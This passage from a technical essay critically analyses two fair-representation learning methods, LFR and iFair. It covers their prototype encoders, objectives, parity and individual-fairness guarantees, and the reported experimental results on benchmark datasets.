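for every prototype, wherever the prototypes are. The squared distance has no such guarantee because it breaks the triangle inequality: the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives only 1 + 1 = 2.

The guarantee uses the learned distance, so it doesn't account for relevant features whose weights are close to 0, and it allows large differences where the weights are large. It also applies only to the probabilities, but iFair outputs the rebuilt records, which can be much further apart if the prototypes are far apart.

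The two distances also give different results for unusual people. Suppose both prototypes are at 0 on a second feature, and the person at 0.9 has a value of 5 on it. This adds 25 to both squared distances and cancels out in the softmax, so the prediction is still 0.42. With the square root, the two distances become 5.08 and 5.12, and the prediction moves to 0.49. Taking the root therefore moves people who are far from every prototype towards an even mixture.

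### What K prototypes can encode

With a single prototype, everyone has the same representation, and any classifier that uses it must give everyone the same prediction. More prototypes allow finer distinctions. For the squared distance, the softmax formula shows how many. The squares of the person's own features appear in every distance and cancel out, which leaves

log(u_nk / u_n1) = 2 Σ_i α_i (v_ki − v_1i) x_ni + constant

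Each of these log ratios is a weighted sum of the person's features plus a constant. K prototypes give K − 1 such sums, which determine the whole representation. With ten prototypes, the encoder reduces the 101 Census columns to nine sums, and with thirty, it reduces the 431 COMPAS columns to 29. The original columns are partly redundant, since the columns for a single categorical feature always add up to a constant before scaling, but the encoder still discards much of the information. In the root version, the log ratios are not linear in the features, but the probabilities still contain only K − 1 independent numbers.

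People who have the same K − 1 sums have the same mixture of prototypes, however much they differ otherwise. Suppose the second feature in the example is a person's repayment history, coded as 0 or 5, with half the people at each value. Of those with a 0, 10 per cent repay their loans, and of those with a 5, 90 per cent do. A bank that knows the history can predict repayment correctly 90 per cent of the time. Both prototypes are at 0 on this feature, so it has no effect on the squared-distance representation. If the first feature is unrelated to repayment, a bank that has only the representation can be right no more than 50 per cent of the time, whatever classifier it uses.

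Lahoti and colleagues attribute iFair's loss of usefulness to the information lost in learning the prototypes. But a small K need not make predictions worse if training uses the right label. With two prototypes, predictions of 0 and 1, and the same weights for everyone, LFR's prediction is

ŷ_n = 1 / (1 + exp(−[2 Σ_i α_i (v_2i − v_1i) x_ni + constant]))

This is logistic regression, and suitable prototypes can produce any coefficients. Two prototypes are therefore enough to match logistic regression on the original records, provided nothing else in the objective pulls them elsewhere. The same two prototypes might be useless for a task that depends on a different weighted sum. iFair learns without labels, so nothing directs its prototypes to the sum that matters for a particular task.

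Software versions of LFR use a small K by default. The open-source fairness library Fairlearn uses two prototypes, and AIF360 uses five. Since the probabilities add up to 1, Fairlearn's default reduces each person to a single number. Ghassemi and Grosse call a discrete representation based on prototypes "very limiting" and then turn to neural-network encoders. LFR's probabilities are continuous, so it can distinguish more than K kinds of people, but only along K − 1 dimensions. Zemel and colleagues themselves suggested that richer representations might improve both classification and transfer to new tasks.

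Even with a small K, the encoder may not be smooth, because two prototypes with a large weight can divide the population almost as sharply as a hard cut-off.

### Finding the prototypes with L-BFGS

Training searches for the prototypes and weights that minimise an objective, a single number that combines the method's goals. For iFair on COMPAS with 30 prototypes, training sets 30 × 431 prototype values and 431 weights, or 13,361 numbers in all. LFR also learns a prediction for each prototype.

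Both papers use the L-BFGS algorithm. It starts from a guess and calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which the objective rises fastest. Newton's method would also calculate how the gradient changes in every direction, but for 13,361 numbers this requires a table of about 179 million entries. L-BFGS instead estimates this information from its last few steps. If a short step changed the gradient a lot, the objective curves sharply in that direction, so the next step there should be small. The algorithm keeps taking steps until the objective barely improves.

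L-BFGS only goes downhill, so it can stop at a solution that is better than its immediate surroundings but not the best overall. Suppose six people have values of 0, 0, 9, 11, 20 and 20 on one feature, and the objective is only the reconstruction loss, the squared difference between original and rebuilt records. With two prototypes and an initial weight of 1, these two solutions are equally good:

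| Prototypes | Who shares a representation | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 15 | 9, 11, 20 and 20 | 102 |
| 5 and 20 | 0, 0, 9 and 11 | 102 |

The starting point can decide which of the two solutions in the table the algorithm finds, and so whether the two people in the middle look like those at the top or those at the bottom. Prototypes at 0 and 20 with a weight of 0.01 would give a far lower loss, about 2.4. But at both solutions in the table, each person's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that a small change in the weight has almost no effect. The gradient is close to zero, and the search stops.

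Lahoti and colleagues therefore started from random values and reported the best of three runs for each setting. A version of the program in Lahoti's *Source code for fairdiverse.search.preprocessing_model.iFair* keeps the run with the lowest objective. It restricts the weights to between 0 and 1 but puts no limit on the prototypes, so steep maps remain possible. It also estimates the gradient by changing each number by 0.001 and recalculating the objective, more than 13,000 times per gradient in the COMPAS example, so extra runs take a lot of computation. Fairlearn and AIF360 let users fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable but does not improve its solution.

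## LFR: accuracy, parity and reconstruction in one objective

LFR finds its prototypes, feature weights and prototype predictions by minimising a single sum:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z measures how unevenly the two groups spread over the prototypes, L_x how badly the representation reconstructs the original records, and L_y how badly it predicts the labels. The objective is a weighted sum of these terms, and the producer chooses the weights A_z, A_x and A_y. L_z is the only fairness term, and it concerns groups, although Zemel and colleagues present LFR as achieving both group and individual fairness.

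### The three terms

The parity term compares average probabilities. Let ū_k⁺ be the average of u_nk, the probability of belonging to prototype k, over the protected group, and ū_k⁻ the average over everyone else. Then

L_z = Σ_k | ū_k⁺ − ū_k⁻ |

If the protected group's average probability for a prototype is 0.30 and everyone else's is 0.20, that prototype adds 0.10 to L_z. The term is 0 when the averages match for every prototype, and it can't exceed 2.

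The reconstruction term is the squared difference between original and rebuilt records:

L_x = Σ_n Σ_i (x_ni − x̂_ni)²

Without the reconstruction term, the encoder could discard everything not needed to predict the label, and the representation would be of little use for any other task.

The label term is the log loss, the usual training loss for logistic regression:

L_y = −Σ_n [ y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n) ]

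A borrower who repays adds 0.11 to it if the model predicted a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the model predicted 0.1.

The terms can conflict. If men earn more than women in the data, L_y favours prototypes to which men and women belong at different rates, while L_z penalises them. L_x can also conflict with L_z, because features that correlate with gender are easier to reconstruct from prototypes that differ by gender. Lahoti and colleagues criticise the objective for burdening training with "too many aspects that cannot be reconciled".

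L_z is computed from the prototypes rather than the final decisions because the producer of the representation can't control what a vendor does with it. In the lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), Pitassi and Zemel, two of LFR's inventors, describe an initial formulation that pits the encoder against an adversary, a second model trained to recover the protected attribute from the representation. Training the two in alternation was unstable. With a finite set of prototypes, the groups can be compared using two short lists of averages.

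### From parity over prototypes to parity of predictions

Averaging LFR's prediction, ŷ_n = Σ_k u_nk w_k, over each group gives

average ŷ in the protected group = Σ_k ū_k⁺ w_k

average ŷ among everyone else = Σ_k ū_k⁻ w_k

If L_z = 0, then ū_k⁺ = ū_k⁻ for every k, and the two averages are equal.

The same step gives a bound when parity is only approximate. The difference between the groups' average predictions is Σ_k (ū_k⁺ − ū_k⁻) w_k. Each group's average probabilities sum to 1, so the gaps ū_k⁺ − ū_k⁻ sum to 0, with the positive gaps totaling L_z/2 and the negative ones −L_z/2. Since every w_k is between 0 and 1, the difference is at most L_z/2. With L_z = 0.04, for example, the difference can't exceed 2 percentage points. The bound also covers a bank that chooses its own w_k, as long as it averages them in the same way.

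LFR's parity penalty, L_z, does not guarantee parity when a bank applies a cut-off. Suppose there are two prototypes, and half the protected group have a probability of 1 for the second prototype and half have 0, while everyone else has 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, so L_z = 0. A bank that accepts people with a probability above 0.6 accepts half the protected group and nobody else. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.4, it accepts everyone else and still only half the protected group. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, including Zemel, make the same criticism in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015). The penalty compares only averages, so information about the group can leak through the rest of the distribution.

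The producer could close this gap by drawing one prototype per person, using the probabilities u_nk, and releasing only the result. With L_z = 0, the drawn prototype would be independent of the group, so any use a bank made of it would preserve parity on average. Zemel and colleagues argue that when L_z is small, the prototype reveals little about the group (their mutual information is low), and this is correct for the drawn prototype. But LFR releases the probabilities themselves, which in the example reveal everyone's group, because only people outside the protected group have the value 0.5.

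### Why the weights cannot be compared directly

Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01. They tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for both A_y and A_z, and also 0 for A_z. The small A_x doesn't necessarily make reconstruction a minor concern, because the three terms are on different scales. As printed, L_x and L_y are sums over everyone in the training data, while L_z compares averages and stays below 2 however many people there are.

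Suppose the training data contain 30,000 people and 100 columns scaled to unit variance, and a quarter of the labels are positive. An encoder that has learned nothing reconstructs everyone as the average person and predicts 0.25 for each. The table shows L_x and L_y for this encoder, and the maximum possible L_z.

| Term | Value as printed | Weights tried | Weighted value | Weighted value if L_x and L_y were averages |
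|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_x | 3,000,000 | 0.01 | 30,000 | 1 |
| L_y | about 16,900 | 0.1 to 10 | 1,690 to 169,000 | 0.06 to 5.6 |
| L_z | 2 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |

If the reconstruction and prediction losses were summed over people, moving from the worst possible parity to perfect parity would improve the objective by at most 20. Even with the smallest A_y, lowering the log loss by 0.007 per person would improve it as much. Parity would therefore have little influence, and reconstruction, despite its weight of 0.01, could count more than a thousand times as much. Parity's relative weight would also depend on the size of the dataset, with the same A_z counting about 147 times less on Health than on German Credit.

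With averages, the three terms are similar in size, and 0.01 is a sensible reconstruction weight for a sum over 100 columns. LFR reached very small parity gaps in the experiments, which suggests that Zemel and colleagues' program used averages. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) define the corresponding losses of their own method as averages and set the reconstruction weight to 0.05 for both methods. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2019) also rescale the parity term, dividing L_z by the number of prototypes. It is therefore hard to judge the influence of reconstruction from a weight of 0.01 without knowing how a program scales each term.

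### How far LFR enforces individual fairness

The Lipschitz condition applies to pairs of people, but no term in LFR's objective compares two people. Zemel and colleagues rely partly on the smoothness of the map from records to probabilities instead, but the objective doesn't penalise a steep map. If a sharp boundary between two similar people lowers the log loss, training will move towards it.

The second substitute is reconstruction, which Lahoti and colleagues call a "proxy for individual fairness". There is some logic to this. If e_n is the distance between person n's original and rebuilt records, the triangle inequality gives

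‖x̂_n − x̂_m‖ ≤ ‖x_n − x_m‖ + e_n + e_m

If LFR accurately rebuilds the records of two similar people, the rebuilt records are also similar. However, LFR predicts from people's probabilities of belonging to each prototype rather than from these records. Suppose everyone has a value of either 0.9 or 1.1 on a single feature, the two prototypes are at these values, and the feature's weight is very large. Each person then belongs almost entirely to one prototype, so the reconstruction loss L_x is practically 0 whatever the prototypes' predictions are. If those predictions are 0 and 1, people only 0.2 apart get opposite predictions, whereas if both are 0.5, everyone gets the same one.

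Reconstruction also rewards the encoder for keeping details that separate similar people, which a classifier can then use.

Pitassi and Zemel's lecture omits the reconstruction term. It lists retaining information about the record among LFR's aims, but gives the "full objective function" as L = A_y L_y + A_z L_z. In that version the prototypes have no position in feature space, so records cannot be reconstructed from them, and only the smooth map still supports individual fairness.

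*Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) reports that LFR substantially raised the predicted probabilities of many people in each class and lowered those of many others. LFR was also less accurate than the paper's method in all five experiments. Large changes are compatible with individual fairness if similar people's predictions change in similar ways, but LFR's objective does not require this.

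### Separate feature weights and the inversion problem

Zemel and colleagues gave LFR separate feature weights for the two groups to address what they call the "inversion" problem, where a quality that predicts success in one group may not do so in the other. In their example, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports predicts it in another. Separate weights let the encoder give more weight to economics grades in the first community and to sports in the second, whereas a single set would force a compromise.

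On Adult, the weight that differed most between the groups was that of "never married", which was larger for women than for men. A difference in this feature therefore adds more to the encoder's distance between two women than between two men. Zemel and colleagues take this as a sign that LFR can adapt to an inverted situation.

The objection to separate weights is that the same record can lead to different representations. Lahoti and colleagues' definition of individual fairness rules this out, because it requires people who are nearly indistinguishable on their non-protected attributes to have nearly indistinguishable representations. A defender of separate weights can reply that people with similar records may still differ in ways that matter for the task. If an economics grade indicates talent in one community but not in the other, two applicants with the same grade, one from each community,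 are not really alike, and it would be a mistake to treat them alike.

The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the learned weights reflect what a feature means in each group. Training chooses the weights to lower the whole objective, so they may also differ because that lowers L_z. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 2, with predictions of 0.1 and 0.9, and every woman in the data has a value of 1.1 and every man 1.2. With a weight of 1 for everyone, the average probability of the second prototype is 0.60 for women and 0.69 for men, so L_z is 0.18. Doubling the weight for women raises their probability to 0.69 and brings L_z to 0. A woman with a value of 1.1 now gets a prediction of 0.65, while a man who applies later with the same value gets 0.58. The encoder has closed the gap between the groups by treating the same record differently, even though the feature may mean the same thing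 for both people.

Some readers will regard that as legitimate affirmative action, but it is a different justification from inversion, and the learned weights do not show which of the two applies. Separate weights also require the producer to know each person's group when encoding the record, which may be a legal problem in the United States. According to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), explicitly using group membership to determine an outcome may count as disparate treatment, although there might be nobody to bring a case if no individual suffered an injustice.

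### The 2013 experiments

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on German Credit, Adult and Health, and compared it with three other methods:

- Logistic regression without any fairness constraint.
- Fair naive Bayes, a method by Kamiran and Calders that changes the training labels. It ranks people with a simple probabilistic classifier, relabels the highest-ranked rejected members of the protected group as accepted until the groups' rates are equal, and trains a new classifier on the result.
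- Regularised logistic regression, a method by Kamishima and colleagues that adds a penalty for predictions that carry information about the protected attribute.

Besides accuracy (yAcc) and consistency, Zemel et al. measured discrimination, the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions. They trained each method with several settings and used validation data to choose either the setting with the least discrimination or the one with the greatest Delta, which is accuracy minus discrimination.

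Neither rule excludes a model that has learned nothing. A constant prediction has no discrimination, so no model can beat it under the first rule. Under the second, a constant "no" scores 0.75 on Adult. Delta also gives accuracy and discrimination equal weight. Edwards and Storkey therefore multiplied discrimination by a factor t and compared methods for values of t from 0 to 3. They found that LFR "could often stick during training" and was sensitive to its settings and starting point. With enough runs it gave good results, but their adversarial method did better over most of this range.

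The search was also uneven, with 30 combinations of A_y and A_z for LFR, five penalty strengths for regularised logistic regression and four variants of fair naive Bayes. LFR's number of prototypes could also be varied. According to slides that summarise the paper's supplement, Zemel and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that more prototypes improved accuracy and worsened fairness.

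Zemel and colleagues concluded that LFR could achieve very low discrimination and fairly high accuracy on all three datasets under both rules. Fair naive Bayes did well on Adult but much worse on Health. Regularised logistic regression limited discrimination more reliably but did not match LFR overall. LFR also had the highest consistency on every dataset.

The LFR paper shows these results as bar charts. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (Raff and Sylvester, 2018) lists exact LFR scores taken from that paper. These scores probably belong to the models with the least discrimination, since the LFR paper charts consistency only for those models. The last two columns of the table give the yAcc of two constant predictions, calculated from positive shares of 70, 25 and 15 per cent.

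| Dataset | LFR yAcc | LFR discrimination | LFR consistency | yAcc if everyone gets the positive share | yAcc if everyone gets the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.591 | 0.004 | 0.941 | 0.580 | 0.700 |
| Adult | 0.702 | 0.001 | 0.811 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| Health | 0.737 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.745 | 0.850 |

On all three datasets, always predicting the more common label would have given higher accuracy than LFR, with perfect consistency and no discrimination. Part of this gap arises because the accuracy measure, yAcc, rewards overconfident predictions. The better comparison is with a model that assigns everyone the same probability, equal to the share of positive labels. LFR clearly beats that model on Adult, barely beats it on German Credit, and does slightly worse on Health.

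The Health scores look like those of a model that gave everyone nearly the same probability. If 15 per cent of patients have a positive label, a constant prediction p has a yAcc of 0.85 − 0.7p, which is 0.737 when p is about 0.16. Its discrimination would be 0 and its consistency 1, as in the table. In their own experiments on this dataset, which included a rerun of LFR, Louizos and colleagues similarly found that every classifier seemed to predict the majority label for every patient.

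The same suspicion applies to Raff and Sylvester's method, which trains a neural network to predict the label while preventing it from predicting the protected attribute. On Health it has an accuracy of 0.849, no discrimination and a consistency of 1.000, which they describe as significantly better than LFR, by 11 percentage points. A model that always predicts "no" would get the same three scores. The 11 points match the difference in yAcc between predicting "no" with certainty and giving everyone a probability of 0.16, so both models could have got their scores without learning anything about individual patients. On Adult, one version of their network scores 0.754, 0.000 and 1.000 on the same measures, which is also consistent with always predicting "no".

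These figures weaken the evidence that LFR improves individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues suggest that consistency was high because the objective rewards preserving information about the records. On Health, and perhaps on German Credit, a more likely explanation is that the predictions were nearly the same for everyone. On Adult, however, a consistency of 0.811 rules out a constant prediction, so LFR distinguished between people while keeping the groups' average predictions within 0.1 percentage points of each other.

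The LFR paper's baselines are also in some doubt. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* proposes a method that repairs the data feature by feature, and compares it with the scores in the LFR paper. On German Credit and Adult, it reports better accuracy than LFR and the other methods at every level of fairness. Even before any repair, its logistic regression was much fairer and more accurate than the one in the LFR paper. The paper suggests that giving the two labels equal weight in training may explain this. However, it reports thresholded accuracy instead of yAcc and drops all unordered categories from the data, so the gap between the two baselines may come as much from measurement as from training.

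### What remains of the protected attribute

For the rest of their analysis, Zemel and colleagues used the models with the greatest Delta. They trained one linear predictor to recover the protected attribute from all the other original features, and another to recover it from the prototype probabilities. They scored both predictors in the same way as yAcc, but with the group in place of the label. On all three datasets, the score was substantially closer to 0.5, which they treat as the level of random guessing, with the prototype probabilities than with the original features.

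L_z made the test's result nearly certain in advance. It makes the groups' average probabilities equal, so any weighted sum of the probabilities has the same average in both groups, and a linear predictor can't do better than always naming the larger group. About two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so the floor is about 0.67, the score from always answering "man", rather than 0.5.

Learning Fair Representations also reports parity on test data. On Adult, men's and women's average probabilities of being mapped to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027, and the other datasets gave similar results. With ten prototypes, L_z would be at most 0.027, and any prediction that, like LFR's, is a weighted average over prototypes could differ on average between men and women by at most 1.4 percentage points. With thirty prototypes, the limit would be about 4 points. Parity therefore carried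 over from the training data to new people. Dwork and colleagues' linear program could not offer this, because it assigns outcomes only to the people it is given.

In a harder test, Louizos and colleagues trained LFR with 50 prototypes and tried to recover the protected attribute from its representation, using logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find non-linear patterns. On Adult, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they compared, but the random forest could still detect the protected attribute. On Health, too, the random forest did better than chance, but logistic regression did not. Such leaks are possible because LFR's predictions were fair to the groups only on average, and a bank with a more flexible classifier could have undone the protection.

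### The transfer test from income to age

Zemel and colleagues also tested whether a representation learned for one task could serve another. They removed age from the Adult records and trained LFR as before, with income as the label and gender as the protected attribute. They then trained a linear predictor of age on the prototype probabilities and, for comparison, another on the original features.

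Accuracy fell by less than 7 per cent and discrimination by more than 97 per cent. The discrimination figure must be relative to the original level, since the groups' average predictions could hardly have been 97 percentage points apart. The accuracy figure is presumably relative too, so if the direct predictor had an accuracy of 0.70, the transferred one would have had at least 0.65.

The fall in discrimination follows from the proof of parity, which holds for any weighted average of the probabilities, whatever the new label. The loss of accuracy is the more informative result, because nothing in the objective guarantees that a representation trained on income will keep information about age. L_x encourages this, but only through features that correlate with age, because age itself was missing from the records. Whether a 7 per cent loss is impressive depends on how well one can predict age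 without any features. If a constant prediction had scored 0.60 in the example above, the drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would have removed half of the accuracy gained by using the original features. Income and age are also related, so an encoder trained to predict income is likely to keep some information about age. A task unrelated to income would have been a harder test of the representation.

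## iFair: preserving distances without labels

No term in LFR's objective compares two people. iFair builds such comparisons into its definition of fairness. Let x*_n be person n's record without the protected features, and x̂_n the rebuilt record that the encoder releases. Lahoti and colleagues call an encoder individually fair if, for every pair of people n and m,

| d(x̂_n, x̂_m) − d(x*_n, x*_m) | ≤ ε

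The distance between two people's representations may differ by at most ε from the distance between their non-protected features. With ε = 0.1, the representations of two applicants who differ only in gender must be within 0.1 of each other, and those of two applicants whose non-protected features are 3 apart must be between 2.9 and 3.1 apart.

Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on differences. iFair's definition also sets a lower limit, so an encoder that gives everyone the same representation fails if any two people are more than ε apart. But the definition applies to representations, not decisions, so a classifier that stretches distances by a factor of L_h can still produce predictions that differ by L_h · ε for two people with identical qualifications.

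Deleting the protected features satisfies the definition exactly, with ε = 0, because the remaining distances are then d(x*_n, x*_m). Deletion leaves proxies such as the postal code in place, and the definition even requires the encoder to keep them, because people with different postal codes differ on a non-protected feature. Lahoti and colleagues concede that one should ideally also consider strong correlations with the protected attribute, but they think this usually goes beyond what experts specify. Anything iFair achieves beyond deletion must therefore come from the rest of the method, mainly from compressing the records through K prototypes.

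### Two loss terms that pull apart

Training does not enforce the definition pair by pair. It minimises

L = λ L_util + μ L_fair

L_fair = Σ_n Σ_m (d(x̂_n, x̂_m) − d(x*_n, x*_m))²

where λ and μ are weights that the producer chooses. L_util is the same reconstruction loss as LFR's L_x. L_fair adds up the squared violations of the definition with ε = 0. Labels and groups do not appear anywhere.

Since L_fair is a sum, a low value does not guarantee a small ε. A thousand people form a million ordered pairs. If the distance between two of them is off by 10 and all other distances are exact, the average squared violation is only 0.0002.

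The two terms also treat protected features differently. L_util includes them, so it rewards the encoder for rebuilding each person's gender, while L_fair compares the representations with distances that leave gender out. Take two applicants who differ only in gender, coded as 0 and 2. An encoder that returns both records unchanged has an L_util of 0, but an L_fair of 8, because their distance should be 0 instead of 2 and the pair counts twice. An encoder that gives both applicants a 1 has an L_fair of 0 and an L_util of 2. The best compromise is to return 1 − t and 1 + t, where t minimises 2λ(1 − t)² + 8μt². This gives

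t = λ / (λ + 4μ)

With equal weights, t is 0.2 and the rebuilt values are 0.8 and 1.2, which still reveal who is who. If μ is ten times λ, the values are 0.98 and 1.02.

This calculation gives gender a weight of 1 in the distance. If its weight α is 0, the encoder gives the two applicants the same representation. This improves fairness but makes reconstruction less accurate, though the loss increases only slightly on real data. With 101 columns of unit variance, failing to reconstruct one adds about 1 per cent of the loss of an encoder that has learned nothing.

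Proxies are harder to remove because keeping them lowers both loss terms. Lahoti (2021), in *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, argues that training still pushes their weights down. With few prototypes, correlated features have to share them, so a proxy brings in information about the protected attribute and distorts the distances that L_fair is meant to preserve. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026), in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, likewise hope that strong proxies will get weights near zero, which would let a reader identify them from the weights. Lahoti's argument is plausible but incomplete, because L_fair also penalises merging people who differ on the proxy.

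In L_fair, Lahoti and colleagues apply the same weighted distance to original records and representations. If every weight were 0, all distances would be 0 and so would L_fair, even though everyone would have the same representation. Only L_util penalizes this solution. Lahoti's program avoids the problem by calculating the original distances once, before training, from the non-protected features and without the learned weights, so identical representations no longer match the distances they are supposed to preserve.

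### What leaving out the labels gains and risks

iFair needs no labels, so a credit bureau with no repayment records can train it, and the bureau's clients can use the learned representation for any downstream task. LFR needs a yes-or-no label, so Lahoti and colleagues could not include it in their ranking experiments.

iFair also needs no protected group named in advance. In the Xing data, women are the minority among candidates for "Field Engineer", and men are the minority for "Daycare". LFR's parity term requires the producer to say which group is which, whereas L_fair requires only the information that gender is a protected feature.

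Under the formula, changing the set of protected attributes requires learning a new representation, although Lahoti and colleagues say it does not. The protected features determine x*_n, so if a new law adds age to the list, every target distance changes and the producer has to train again. Lahoti and colleagues also allow the list to be empty. In that case, returning the original data unchanged would bring both terms to 0, and the objective would have nothing to do with fairness.

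Because iFair trains without labels, its encoder has no signal about which information predicts the outcome. L_util weights errors on all scaled columns equally, so a column that predicts income well matters no more than one that records a rare country of birth. With ten prototypes, the encoder has to discard most of the detail in the records, and it reduces the loss most by keeping whatever helps to rebuild many columns at once. A feature that is useful to a bank but unrelated to the other features is therefore among the first to be lost. L_fair doesn't prevent this, because it also sums differences over all the non-protected features. In LFR, losing such a feature would raise the loss through the label term.

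### Starting weights and the cost of comparing everyone

Lahoti and colleagues test two versions that differ only in their starting feature weights. iFair-a gives every feature a random weight between 0 and 1. iFair-b does the same for non-protected features but starts the protected ones near zero, at 0.0001 in Lahoti's program. Training can raise these weights, but L-BFGS searches only near its current position and may well leave them near zero.

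The different initialization usually improved consistency. Lahoti and colleagues compared iFair-a and iFair-b on three datasets under three tuning rules. iFair-b had higher consistency in seven of the nine comparisons and tied in one. In the remaining comparison, on German Credit with tuning for both AUC and consistency, iFair-a scored 0.90 and iFair-b 0.85.

L_fair makes both versions slow because it covers every pair of people. Lahoti and colleagues write that they avoid a quadratic number of comparisons by measuring distances only between people and prototypes, but that is true of the encoder, not of L_fair. If a third of the Census data were used for training, the training set would contain 16,281 people, and each evaluation of the objective would go through all 265 million ordered pairs.

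*iFlipper* (2022), which proposes a rival method that changes training labels, reports that on 3,700 COMPAS training records, LFR took 13 minutes on average and iFair took more than eight hours. On Adult's 27,133 training records, iFair needed over 24 hours, so the experiments used a random sample instead.

Doubling the number of people doubles L_util but quadruples L_fair, because L_fair sums over pairs. With the sums as printed, the same λ and μ therefore put more emphasis on fairness in a larger dataset.

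### The synthetic test

Before using real data, Lahoti and colleagues compared iFair and LFR on 100 simulated people with two ordinary features, X1 and X2, and one protected feature. They drew X1 and X2 from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, one round and one stretched along a diagonal. They assigned people to the protected group in three ways: at random with a probability of 0.3, whenever X1 was at most 3, and whenever X2 was at most 3. X1, X2 and the labels stayed the same in all three versions. They tuned both methods for consistency.

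The scores come from Lahoti's thesis. Parity is one minus the gap between the groups' average predictions. Equality of opportunity, another form of group fairness, considers only people with a positive label. Its score is one minus the gap between the groups in the share of these people correctly predicted to be positive. Higher is better in every column.

| Protected group | Method | Accuracy | Consistency | Parity | Equality of opportunity |
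|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | iFair | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Random | LFR | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| X1 at most 3 | iFair | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| X1 at most 3 | LFR | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| X2 at most 3 | iFair | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| X2 at most 3 | LFR | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Lahoti and colleagues conclude that iFair does better on every measure except statistical parity. In the third case, it does better on parity too, although both methods score very poorly. LFR scores only 0.13 on parity despite being trained to equalise the groups. Tuning for consistency allowed the search to give the parity term a weight of 0, which would explain the low score.

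The test does show that iFair's representations hardly changed when the group assignments changed, while LFR's changed visibly. One would expect this difference from iFair's definition and LFR's separate treatment of groups.

The advantage in accuracy is weaker evidence. It amounts to eight to ten people out of 100, and the three cases share the same people and labels, so they aren't independent trials. The test also avoids iFair's main risk, which is losing the features that predict the label. Real records have dozens or hundreds of columns, but the test has just two ordinary features, and an encoder that reconstructs both well can hardly lose the predictive one.

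Lahoti and colleagues see the test as support for their criticism that LFR pursues too many goals. In an early version of their paper, they claimed that accuracy and individual fairness do not conflict directly. In the later version, they say only that the two conflict less than accuracy and group fairness do.

### Classification on COMPAS, Census and Credit

For the real datasets, Lahoti and colleagues split the records at random into training, validation and test sets and trained logistic regression on each representation. They tried 0, 0.05, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 for each weight in the objective, and 10, 20 and 30 prototypes. This gives 108 combinations for iFair and 648 for LFR, which has a third weight. If they tried every combination, they had more chances to find a good setting for LFR.

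They then picked settings by three rules: highest AUC, highest consistency, and highest harmonic mean of the two. When they tuned for consistency alone, every method came close to a constant prediction, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.53. The table therefore shows the models tuned for the harmonic mean. "Full data" means logistic regression on the original records. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores, so its third decimal is not reliable.

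| Dataset | Representation | Accuracy | AUC | Consistency | Harmonic mean of AUC and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Full data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.733 |
| COMPAS | LFR | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.692 |
| COMPAS | iFair-a | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.696 |
| COMPAS | iFair-b | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.702 |
| Census | Full data | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.830 |
| Census | LFR | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.832 |
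| Census | iFair-a | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.748 |
| Census | iFair-b | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.765 |
| Credit | Full data | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.715 |
| Credit | LFR | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.699 |
| Credit | iFair-a | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.698 |
| Credit | iFair-b | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.697 |

iFair-b's gains and losses are remarkably similar across the datasets. It removed about 30 per cent of the disagreement between neighbours: from 0.16 to 0.11 on COMPAS, from 0.10 to 0.07 on Census and from 0.22 to 0.15 on Credit. In exchange, it gave up about 45 per cent of the AUC above chance, which fell from 0.15 to 0.08, from 0.27 to 0.15 and from 0.16 to 0.09.

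Lahoti's thesis describes the trade-off more favourably, as a 9 per cent rise in consistency for a 1.3 per cent drop in accuracy on Credit. But nearly constant models had an accuracy of 0.72 on Credit, only 0.02 below models trained on the original data, so accuracy had little room to fall. AUC there dropped by 11 per cent.

Lahoti and colleagues used the harmonic mean of AUC and consistency for tuning, and the original data scored higher than iFair-b on this measure on all three datasets. The measure is also lenient, because a constant prediction, with an AUC of 0.5 and a consistency of 1, scores 0.667, not far below iFair-b on COMPAS and Credit.

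iFair-b lost more AUC than a simple lottery with the same consistency would have. A bank could train on the original data and, before each batch of applicants, run a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of rejecting the whole batch. On Census, the expected consistency would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.93, the same as iFair-b's, and the expected AUC would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.69, compared with iFair-b's 0.65. Lotteries that matched iFair-b's consistency on COMPAS and Credit would have AUCs of about 0.60 and 0.61, slightly above iFair-b's 0.58 and 0.59. A fair representation ought to outperform such a lottery, which nobody would recommend using.

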